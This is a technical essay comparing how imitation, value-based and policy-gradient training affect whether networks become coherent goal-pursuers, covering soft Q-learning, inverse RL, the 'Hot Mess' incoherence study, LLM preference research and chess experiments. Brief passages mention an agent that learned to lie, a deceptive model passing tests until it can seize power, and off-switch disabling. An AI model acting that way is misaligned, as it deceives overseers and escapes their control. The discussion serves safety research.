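### Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that language models learn by predicting text, which may take more skill than writing it. This matters for imitation, which looks like the hardest case for the training-pressure view because a copy should be no better than the original. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer multiplied 83 by 97 to get 8,051, but a model that has read "8,051" must factor it to predict the next number, which is harder. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models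 to manage this with large primes.

Ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, so a model that predicts it well has to anticipate the finding. A writer can spend an hour on a rap verse that the model must predict with one pass through its layers for each token. Predicting human mistakes also takes skill. An actress who knows you well enough to reproduce your errors is not necessarily as error-prone as you are.

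Yudkowsky concluded in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text is harder than being a human. One reader objected in the comments that brains also learn to predict their inputs, and that predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet. We can compare the difficulty of two tasks only if we specify how well each must be done. Yudkowsky agreed, and replied that he was answering people who think a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. That narrower point holds because better-than-human inference would still lower the model's prediction error, but it doesn't tell us how capable any actual network will become.

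Another critic observed that the title is about what these models *are*, while the argument is about what they are trained to do. Turner's objection to treating trained agents as reward optimizers is similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also argues that a language model is a next-token predictor in the same sense that a person is a next-sensation predictor, and that this doesn't rule out other kinds of thinking in either.

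Much of the text on the internet was written by people trying to achieve something. Learning to predict it well may teach a network to reason about means and ends, much as a behavior-cloned policy could learn from the demonstrators who carried maps. Turner's critic thinks this is how pretraining produces agents, if the network is large enough and trained on enough text by agents. The critic would not expect the same from a small network, or from text that a program generated from random word statistics. However, the goals would be those of whichever writer the model is predicting, so pretraining could produce skillful planning without one stable set of goals.

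### One formula for values and probabilities

There is also a mathematical argument for the view, which starts with a small change to what the agent maximizes. In addition to reward, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The size of the bonus depends on the entropy of the policy:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. If the bonus has weight τ, called the temperature, the agent in state *s* should choose the probabilities that maximize

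$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) + \tau H(\pi)$$

To find them, we define a value V and a candidate policy π*:

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau}$$

This choice of V makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second equation rearranges to Q = V + τ log π*, and substituting that into the objective gives

$$V(s) - \tau \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}$$

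The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and its score is V. Here Q, known as a soft Q-function, includes the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later.

At the junction, Q is 9 for right and 3 for left, and the corridor offers no further choices. An agent with a temperature of 1 turns right 99.75% of the time, and one with a temperature of 10 turns right about 65% of the time. If the corridor's reward were only 3.4, the agent with a temperature of 1 would turn right 51.5% of the time, while an argmax agent would always turn right. The clone turns right 60% of the time, which happens to be the optimal policy for the true rewards at a temperature of 14.8.

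### The same update

In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) partially explain why Q-learning often works even though the values it learns are very inaccurate. They suggest that Q-learning may be making policy-gradient updates, though no one designed it to.

The proof is short for a single decision. A network outputs Q, and the formula above turns Q into a policy, so Q = V + τ log π. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared gap between Q and the return G that the agent observes. The gradient of half that squared gap is

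$$(Q - G)\,\nabla Q = (Q - G)\,(\tau \nabla \log \pi + \nabla V)$$

Averaging this over actions sampled from the agent's own policy turns the ∇log π term into −τ times the gradient of expected reward plus entropy bonus. Since learning moves against the gradient of the error, this term gives a policy-gradient step. The ∇V term improves V as an estimate of the same total. Together, the two terms give an actor-critic update. The full proof extends this to decisions over many steps.

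To check this result at the junction, suppose both estimates start at 0 and the temperature is 1, so the agent turns each way half the time. Before scaling by the learning rate, Q-learning adds an average of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to the estimate for right and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the estimate for left. Both updates include a shared increase of 3, which raises V without changing the probabilities. The remaining 1.5, added for right and subtracted for left, shifts the probabilities and equals the push that REINFORCE gave the logit at even odds.

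The proof works for any network, provided that the same network supplies both Q and the policy and that the agent learns from actions sampled from its current policy. It also gives the error in V a weight of 1/τ relative to the policy part. Schulman and colleagues tested the result on Atari games with a temperature τ of 0.01, which implies a weight of 100, but that weight made both methods unstable, so they used their normal 0.5 for both. The two learning curves were then almost identical in most games. This shows that the equivalence holds under noisy sampling, but the Q-learner in this test was an actor-critic program with a different update formula. Ordinary Q-learners often learn from old experience and explore by acting at random, so the result applies less well to them.

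The equivalence helps explain why the earlier Q-learner soon learned to lie while the policy-gradient agent could stay honest. A soft Q-learner that samples from its own policy and starts out as honest as the policy-gradient agent would also be very slow to learn to lie, because it would almost never try lying. The contrast therefore comes mostly from how the agents explore rather than from learning values.

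### Reading values from a clone

We can also use the formula to work backwards from a policy's probabilities to its values. If the policy is soft-optimal, then Q − V = τ log π, so the probabilities and the temperature τ determine the difference in value between any two actions. Suppose a clone chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the values of Q − V, known as advantages, are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. All three are negative because V includes the entropy bonus and Q leaves out the bonus for the current step. The first action beats the second by 1.25, and the second beats the third by 0.69. A temperature of 10 would multiply all these numbers by ten, and we can't determine the temperature from the clone's behavior.

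Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) use this to improve cloned policies in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*. They train a clone, calculate a reward for each action from how much more likely the clone is to take it than a reference policy is, and then run reinforcement learning on that reward. If the reference policy is equally likely to take each of the three actions, the rewards at a temperature of 1 are 0.74, −0.51 and −1.20.

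Reinforcement learning at the same temperature would change nothing, because the clone is already optimal for this reward, so they lower the temperature. For a single decision, halving it squares the clone's probabilities and rescales them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the agent mostly does more of what the demonstrators usually did. Over many steps, the agent also has a reason to return to familiar situations after a mistake, because copying the demonstrators there gives a positive reward, while situations unlike the recordings should give a reward of about 0.

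### Why the values do not give the clone a goal

To get from values to a reward, we subtract the discounted value of the next state from Q. But the clone's probabilities fix only Q − V, so we are free to choose V. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the rewards compatible with a policy are exactly those of the form

$$r_f(s,a) = f(s) + \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[f(s')]$$

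where *f* can be any suitable function of the state. With *f* = 0, each action's reward is simply the logarithm of its probability. Every policy that gives each action some chance is soft-optimal for this reward, including one that twitches at random. Shah raised the same problem for coherence arguments.

At the junction, the choice of *f* determines which goal the clone appears to have. With a temperature of 1 and *f* = 0, the reward is −0.51 for turning right, −0.92 for turning left, and 0 in the corridor. This describes an agent that slightly prefers turning right and places no value on the corridor itself. A different *f* gives 3 for turning left, −5.59 for turning right, and 10 in the corridor. This describes an agent that accepts a large penalty for turning right to get the reward in the corridor. Both reward functions lead to turning right exactly 60% of the time.

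The two agents would behave differently if someone bricked up the corridor and both replanned with full knowledge of the wall. The first would still turn right 60% of the time, and the second about once in 5,000 visits. This is why Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need behavior from more than one setting. They proved that we can recover the reward up to a constant if the agent pursues it in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. Their result assumes that the agent re-optimizes in each setting. A clone trained only on the old junction doesn't re-optimize, so testing it with the wall would show that it has a habit rather than uncover a hidden reward.

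### Language models as value functions

A language model turns its logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, into probabilities by the same exponential formula. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. Adding a constant to all the logits at one point in a text changes the implied reward but not the model's behavior.

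*Generalist Reward Models* (2025) goes further, claiming that a powerful general-purpose reward model is already latent in any model trained on next-token prediction. Such a reward can be useful to engineers because it encodes what the model learned about which continuations are likely, but that doesn't show that the model pursues it. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the reward is unique, but only by selecting the smallest one that fits the data. That convention is sensible, but it doesn't show which of the compatible rewards, if any, the network represents.

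Wentworth's stricter definition of coherence, which counts only final outcomes, also fails to separate coherent language models from incoherent ones when each finished text is its own outcome. If the reward for each finished text is τ times the logarithm of the probability that the model writes it, with no reward along the way and no discounting, the model is exactly soft-optimal whatever it writes. In Wentworth's number game, the values along different routes to the same number have to agree, but a text has only one route to it, token by token, so that constraint doesn't apply. We can test a language model's coherence only by looking at outcomes that many different texts could produce, such as whether a program runs or a customer gets a refund.

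A policy's implied values are more informative when training has deliberately shaped them. Rafailov and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other, and found that adding a simple search for likely answers meaningfully improved the trained model's results. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) rewrote a method for inferring rewards as ordinary next-token training plus a term that links the values at successive steps. Imitation and value learning can thus differ by a single term in the training objective. *IR$^3$* (2026) compares a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback with a baseline model, and looks for a reward that would explain the difference. This comes closer to measuring training pressure, though the paper acknowledges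 that many rewards would produce the same policy.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

*A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) points out that standard Q-learning is the limit of soft Q-learning as the temperature goes to zero. In that limit the policy becomes an argmax, which, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, reveals only which action has the highest value, not by how much it leads. Small errors can completely reverse an argmax agent's choice, but they matter much less at a temperature of 1, where cutting the estimate for right from 3.06 to 2.94 lowers how often the agent turns right only from 51.5% to 48.5%. The equivalence therefore doesn't cover the difference that worries people most about value-based agents.

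Many actor-critic systems also use separate neural networks for the actor and the critic, so the formula linking values to probabilities may not hold between them. Even if it holds on every training example, the two networks can generalize differently.

The values read from a clone are also unreliable away from its training data. Watson and colleagues found that typical network policies for continuous control have undefined behavior there and tend to collapse to the limits of the action range. The recovered reward has the same problem, so they altered the network so that the policy returns to the reference policy in unfamiliar situations. Even perfect knowledge of a policy would not tell us the reward everywhere, because *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that we can change the reward freely in situations that the optimal policy never reaches. Those can include the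 ones that matter most for safety, such as a first real chance to seize resources or disable an off switch.

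## The case that large trained networks are not coherent optimizers

The views described so far all allow that enough of the right training could produce a network that steadily pursues a goal. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher now at Anthropic, argued that this may become less likely as systems grow more intelligent, because more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the "hot mess theory". As evidence, he noted that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. His theory conflicts with a usual assumption behind fears about misaligned superintelligence, which is that it would be "supercoherent", meaning far more consistent than any person or organization.

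Sohl-Dickstein's first evidence was a survey of 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked the same 60 by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter were ranked as less coherent. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, though, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a clever agent may look incoherent only because we don't understand its plans.

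He also acknowledges that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. He treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's raw capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 50% has an effectiveness of 50. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't show that smarter systems are less dangerous.

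### Why a network might not become an optimizer

Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on AI systems in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, a system whose state changes step by step according to a rule. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a long answer traces a path through a huge space of possible states. Very few dynamical systems move toward the minimum of one fixed function (the set that do has measure zero), so developers should expect to work hard to get one.

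The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero among possible systems, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and replied that his point was that developers have to work for almost every interesting property. The measure-zero argument therefore doesn't show that coherent optimization is harder to train than anything else. It also applies equally to Q-networks and imitation-trained policies, since neither is an optimizer before training.

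A second argument is that errors accumulate over a long task and scatter the results unless something corrects them along the way. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with variance 1. After 100 steps, the total error has a variance of 100. If the agent removes half of its accumulated error at every step, the variance never exceeds about 1.33. Hägele and colleagues note, however, that actions in the real world are often irreversible.

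### Variance as a share of error

Their measure needs a task with a known target, which an agent attempts many times. Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the target, and variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. With squared errors,

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Two hypothetical coding agents take the same two tests, where a pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the target is 1. The first agent always passes test A and always fails test B. The second passes each test half the time. Both have an average error of 0.5. The first agent's results never vary, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second agent's average result on each test is 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Half its error is variance, so its incoherence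 is 0.5.

More generally, an agent that passes a test with probability *p* has an error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence on that test is *p*. Across many tests, the measure equals the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed where the agent has just failed. This is useful to know, but it differs from the ordinary meaning of incoherence. If the target is to turn right at the junction, the clone that turns right 60% of the time scores 0.6, an agent that turns right 99% of the time scores 0.99, and an agent that always turns left scores 0.

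### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about safety-relevant attitudes such as a wish to survive. They collected at least 30 answers per question. They used the pass-or-fail calculation above for the software tasks and a related formula based on probabilities for multiple choice.

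Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that incoherence rises with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Question difficulty does not fully explain this, although one reader called the finding trivial because harder questions take longer and produce more mistakes. In the pass-or-fail version, making every test equally harder *lowers* incoherence. When they split answers to the same question at the median length, the longer half was also much more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar. These results do not rule out that models run long because they have already gone off track.

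A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E*. But an agent can't average over several attempts when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a database.

The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest group incoherence stayed level or rose, with noisy results. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that in the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. These results count against the assumption that scale alone makes the remaining errors systematic, but they don't support a general law that smarter models are less coherent.

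### An imitator trained to copy an optimizer

The most relevant experiment for comparing training methods is a synthetic one, in which Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to copy an optimizer. The task was to reach the lowest point of a bowl in four dimensions:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top} A\,(x-b)$$

The lowest point is *b*, and the matrix *A* sets the bowl's shape, which curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. The demonstrator was a hand-written program that looked at the slope and always moved a distance of 0.005 straight downhill:

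$$u = -0.005\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert}$$

The researchers generated 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each from random starting points, which gave about 80 million pairs of position and step. They wrote each pair as a string of digits and signs and trained transformers to predict the step from the position. This is behavioral cloning, so the models never received a reward for getting lower.

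The researchers then ran each model on its own predictions. From each of 4,096 starting points, the model read its position, wrote a step, moved, and repeated this 2,048 times. The researchers measured how far the end points lay from *b* on average (the bias) and how widely they scattered (the variance). As the models grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

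The critic replies that the small models missed because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. A commenter defends the result as at least some evidence that models learn the right target first. The setup limits the strength of that evidence, since every demonstration led to the same minimum and there was no rival goal to learn. The models also always wrote their most probable digits, so two runs from the same point would be identical. "Variance" here measures how much the end point depends on the starting point, whereas in the language-model tests it measures how much repeated attempts at one question differ.

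The demonstrator may also have contributed to the result, because its fixed-length steps overshoot the minimum. In one dimension, a demonstrator 0.002 to the right of the minimum moves 0.005 and lands 0.003 to the left, then steps back and keeps alternating between the two points. Runs from different starting points would finish scattered on both sides of the minimum, with an average close to it. Nearly all of the demonstrator's error would then be variance, so a perfect copy would have an incoherence near 1.

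The experiment shows how an imitator of an optimizer fails, but not whether a value-based agent would fail in the same way. Training the same networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting lower, would help answer that. A reward-trained agent would learn from its own drift, whereas a clone gets no feedback when it drifts away from the demonstrated paths.

### What a share of error leaves out

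The central criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* is that incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of 99.9%, yet it almost never misses its target. The critic sees no reason for such a score to reassure us about what a superintelligence would do.

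Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be much preferable to one whose errors were mostly bias, because when it did something its developers hadn't trained it to do, its copies would not all do the same thing, and no one copy would keep doing it over time. He accepted that the first announcement of the results was careless, and the revised version states that the measure concerns the composition of errors. In another reply, someone who appears to be a coauthor suggested the name "cross-sample error-consistency", which is clumsier but more accurate.

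His reply works for errors that the tests bring out. The two sides also disagreed about a deceptive model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. Sohl-Dickstein says that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome we don't want. That is true once the model acts, but while it is still passing its tests it adds no bias of this kind, and its ordinary mistakes could be as scattered as any other model's.

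Another commenter noted that good play often requires randomness. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, playing each move a third of the time, and a measure applied to the moves would treat this variation as noise. Scoring the player's average result over many games would avoid the problem.

The measure also needs a target, so it can't easily be applied to open-ended goals. For safety questions without answer options, Hägele and colleagues could only convert the answers into vectors and measure their spread, which again grew with the length of reasoning. They also state that their tasks involved no meaningful error in the training objective. They worry that such an error, where it exists, would come to dominate as models improve and the other sources of error shrink.

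### The claim that preferences become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models which of two outcomes they preferred, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

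They then checked whether one set of utilities could explain the answers. Their model gives each outcome *x* a utility with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. This formula predicted the answers of larger models better. Preference cycles like the one with the cookie, pizza and carrot fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Coin flips would produce them 25% of the time.

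Mazeika and colleagues ran a test that comes close to Wentworth's definition of coherence. They described 20 situations in which a starting state leads to a good or bad end state with given probabilities. If the good end state is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a starting state with a 70% chance of the good one should be worth 7. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

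When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, so the utilities did not predict many of their answers.

These results and the hot mess results can both be true. Answering "A" or "B" takes one token, so errors can't accumulate, while fixing a software bug can take hundreds of actions. A model could have stable preferences among outcomes and still be unreliable at achieving the ones it prefers.

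### Objections to the preference results

Part of the apparent structure may come from forcing the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with and without a neutral option. A ranking appeared when the model had to choose, and the paper concludes that such answers largely result from how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues do partly allow for indifference, by presenting each pair of options in both orders and averaging the answers. GPT-4o picked "A" whether "A" was $3,000 or a car, so they count that pair as a tie, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

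In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers one statement to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. Each pairing of a ladder with another statement passed if the model never became less likely to choose the ladder's statement as it improved. On average, only 59.5% of the pairings passed. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised the scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

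A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining had the lowest score in the study, 10.1%, while the version with further training scored 79.5% with reasoning off. This gap is weaker evidence that imitation alone leaves a model incoherent than it appears, because the researchers scored the pretrained model from its exact probabilities and the others from 20 answers per pair. Exact probabilities reveal tiny dips that 20 answers would hide, and the pretrained model otherwise followed the upward trend as closely as the best models did. The test also passes any flat curve, including that of a model that always rejects the ladder's statement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and also unusually flat curves. These percentages therefore don't rank models reliably, although every fall in a curve does break the expected order.

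The cycles that remain may not be random. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They found more inconsistency than any single ranking with independent noise could produce. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better, much as a policy that imitates three demonstrators can reproduce the voting paradox. Such a mixture would fit a model that learned from many writers. But mixtures also appeared for city populations, where the models' values hardly matter, and one ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task.

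*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) raises the objection that bears most directly on goal pursuit. Zhou and Ackerman replicated the main result in seven models, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing the outcome. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve. The models' orderly preferences therefore didn't act as incentives in these tasks.

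### Measuring coherence from the policy alone

In a 2024 project, researchers tried to detect coherence in agents that can't answer questions. They used Taxi, a small grid game in which the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off at the right place. They trained 100 Q-tables for 1,000 episodes each. Half learned from sparse rewards, with random values only at the states that end an episode, and half from dense rewards, with a random value for every move. The researchers assumed that an agent pursuing a few final outcomes is more coherent than one collecting small rewards everywhere.

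The researchers turned each table into a policy by taking the argmax, then trained neural networks to tell the two groups of policies apart. They hid the table values from the networks because tables trained on sparse rewards tended to contain smaller numbers, which the networks could have relied on. If a network gives a policy a probability *c* of coming from the sparse group, the policy's coherence score is *c*/(1 − *c*). A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9, and 0.5 gives 1.

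The classifiers' ratings broadly matched the researchers' intuitions. Agents trained on Taxi's normal reward, which is fairly sparse, were rated more coherent than copies with 70 to 80 of their actions changed so that they got stuck in loops. As the researchers trained agents on the normal reward for longer, the rating rose at first but began to fall after about 10,000 episodes. They did not take the fall as a sign that the agents had become less coherent. The classifier's examples had all been trained for 1,000 episodes, so its ratings were apparently unreliable for policies trained for much longer. The researchers worried that it was partly measuring something other than coherence.

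### Comparing the three kinds of agent fairly

A measure that compares value-based agents, policy-gradient agents and imitators must rely only on their behavior, because an imitator stores no values and a Taxi agent has no stated preferences. The Taxi classifier uses only behavior, but it would need examples from all three training methods, matched for skill and amount of training.

The bias-variance measure also works for any agent with a known target, as long as researchers report both bias and variance instead of only their ratio. They also have to use the same rule for picking actions for every agent they compare, since the clone at the junction has a variance of 0.24 when it samples and zero when it takes the argmax.

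Neither measure identifies which goal an agent pursues. A definition by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy comes closer. It looks for the utility function that the policy serves best, after subtracting a penalty for the function's complexity. The penalty is large for Shah's twitching robot, because a utility function that rewards an arbitrary series of twitches has to list them all. Searching every utility function is impossible for a large system, but researchers could approximate the search in a game as small as Taxi.

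Like the two tic-tac-toe players, a Q-learner and a perfect clone of its policy would score the same on all of these measures until the map changed and each kept learning by its own method.

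## Value prediction against imitation on the same chess data

A fair test of value prediction against imitation would change only what the network learns to predict, and keep the same network, teacher and rule for picking actions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues came close to this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and labelled them with Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations. They then trained the same transformer architecture on three targets.

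### How each network plays

The action-value network takes a position and a legal move and predicts the winning chance that Stockfish gives that move. The state-value network takes only a position and predicts the winning chance of the player whose turn it is. The cloning network also takes only a position and predicts which move Stockfish rated highest.

To play a turn, the action-value program scores every legal move and picks the highest. The state-value program scores the position each legal move would lead to and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The clone plays its most probable move. All three use argmax, so differences in what they learned aren't confounded with differences in how they choose moves. Computing time is still a confounder, because the value programs run their networks about 30 times per turn and the clone runs its network once.

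Ruoss and colleagues compared the targets using networks with 9 million parameters, trained on 1 million of the games:

| Target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| State-values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 |
| Stockfish's move (cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |

A player solves a puzzle only by finding the whole winning sequence. The rank correlation compares the network's ordering of the legal moves with Stockfish's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

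The clone chose Stockfish's move almost as often as the state-value player did, but it solved far fewer puzzles. One likely reason is that its training treats all wrong moves alike. If Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 71%, 70% and 20%, the clone's label marks the 71% move as right and doesn't distinguish between the other two. The clone also wasn't trained to rank the other moves, so its low rank correlation is unsurprising.

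Puzzle scores are an imperfect guide to playing strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a strong chess network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its Elo rating, which is based on results against other players, fell by 258 points. A player rated 250 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 81%, with draws counting as half.

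### Equal numbers of examples

The action-value network also had far more training examples. A position has about 29 legal moves on average, so it supplies about 29 action-values but only one state-value and one best move. The million games in this comparison gave 1.6 billion action-values and about 55 million each of state-values and best moves. The full set of 10 million games gives 15.3 billion action-values and about 530 million of each of the others.

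To check whether this explained the result, Ruoss and colleagues trained all three networks on 40 million examples each and had them play a tournament:

| Target | Elo lead over the clone, same games | Elo lead over the clone, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action-values | 492 | 252 |
| State-values | 257 | 264 |

With equal data, the difference between action-values and state-values disappeared, but the clone was still about 250 points behind both, so the number of examples can't explain that gap. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the cloning labels contain less information, because Stockfish scores every legal move to find the best one, but the labels don't include the scores. They expected that training the clone on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

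A later network gives some support to this guess. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained it on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, had played against itself. (Miłosz and colleagues later used the same network.) Its move output learned to predict how Leela's search had divided its effort among the moves, and its value output learned to predict the result of the game. The network reached 2374 Elo when it played by the move output alone and 2466 when it played by the value output. This 92-point gap is much smaller than the 250-point gap, although the network, teacher and data were all different, and playing by the value output took about 20 times as much computation. The move output also had a higher rating than the largest action-value network from Ruoss and colleagues, which reached 2299 with over 50 times the computation per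 turn.

With less data, cloning can beat state-value prediction. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, repeated the comparison with 7-million-parameter networks and 100,000 games. The clone reached 1467 Elo and the state-value player 1078. The action-value player reached 1521, but it had about 29 times as many training examples as either of the others. The state-value player may have done badly because argmax tends to pick moves whose values are overestimated, and a poorly trained network overestimates many of them.

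Ye and colleagues also trained a network to predict Stockfish's next move together with the moves and positions that should follow it. The network reached a rating of 1995 without training on any values, but it also used more computation than the clone because it refines its prediction over 20 rounds before each move. Predicting the positions was essential. In a smaller run on 10,000 games, a version that predicted only the moves matched Stockfish's choice 15% of the time, against 22% for the plain clone and 41% for the version with positions. The amount of Stockfish's analysis that the labels preserve seems to matter more than whether they are values or moves.

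### Wandering between winning plans

Value prediction also caused a weakness in positions the program should have won easily. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a winning chance. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these outputs to 100%, so a mate in three had the same value as a mate in thirty.

In one game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter action-value player could force mate in three with one knight move or in five with another. Both moves fell into the highest of the ranges the network uses for its predictions, and the program played the slower one. It keeps no record of its earlier moves, so it can switch back and forth between winning plans without completing any of them. Each extra move adds a small chance of a mistake, and the program sometimes drew or lost games it had practically won. It also can't tell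 when it is repeating a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to work around this. If the program and Stockfish both score all of the program's top five moves above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest.

Under Wentworth's definition, the wandering would not be incoherent, because all the tied moves lead to a win if the program follows up correctly. The program wanders because the labels ignore how long a win takes. A discount of 0.99 per move would make mate in three worth 97.0% and mate in five worth 95.1%, which is enough to put them in different ranges. A value-based agent trained on those labels would then rate the faster mate higher, which would favor finishing the game.

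Cloning would not automatically solve the problem, because Ruoss and colleagues took the clone's labels from the same scores and broke ties arbitrarily, so those labels don't favor the fastest mate either. An imitator that samples its moves can also miss a mate that it rates as the most probable move. Miłosz and colleagues give an endgame in which only one of 24 legal moves is checkmate. Their imitator assigns that move a probability of 68.7%, so it would miss the mate almost a third of the time if it sampled, but would always find it if it played its most probable move. They use the network's own value estimate to set how much randomness to allow. When the game is practically decided according to that estimate, the program plays almost deterministically, and in this endgame it chooses the mate virtually every time.

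### What search adds

Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela with parts of each system switched off. Here are the Elo ratings, with puzzle accuracy in brackets:

| Engine | Policy network only | Value network only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

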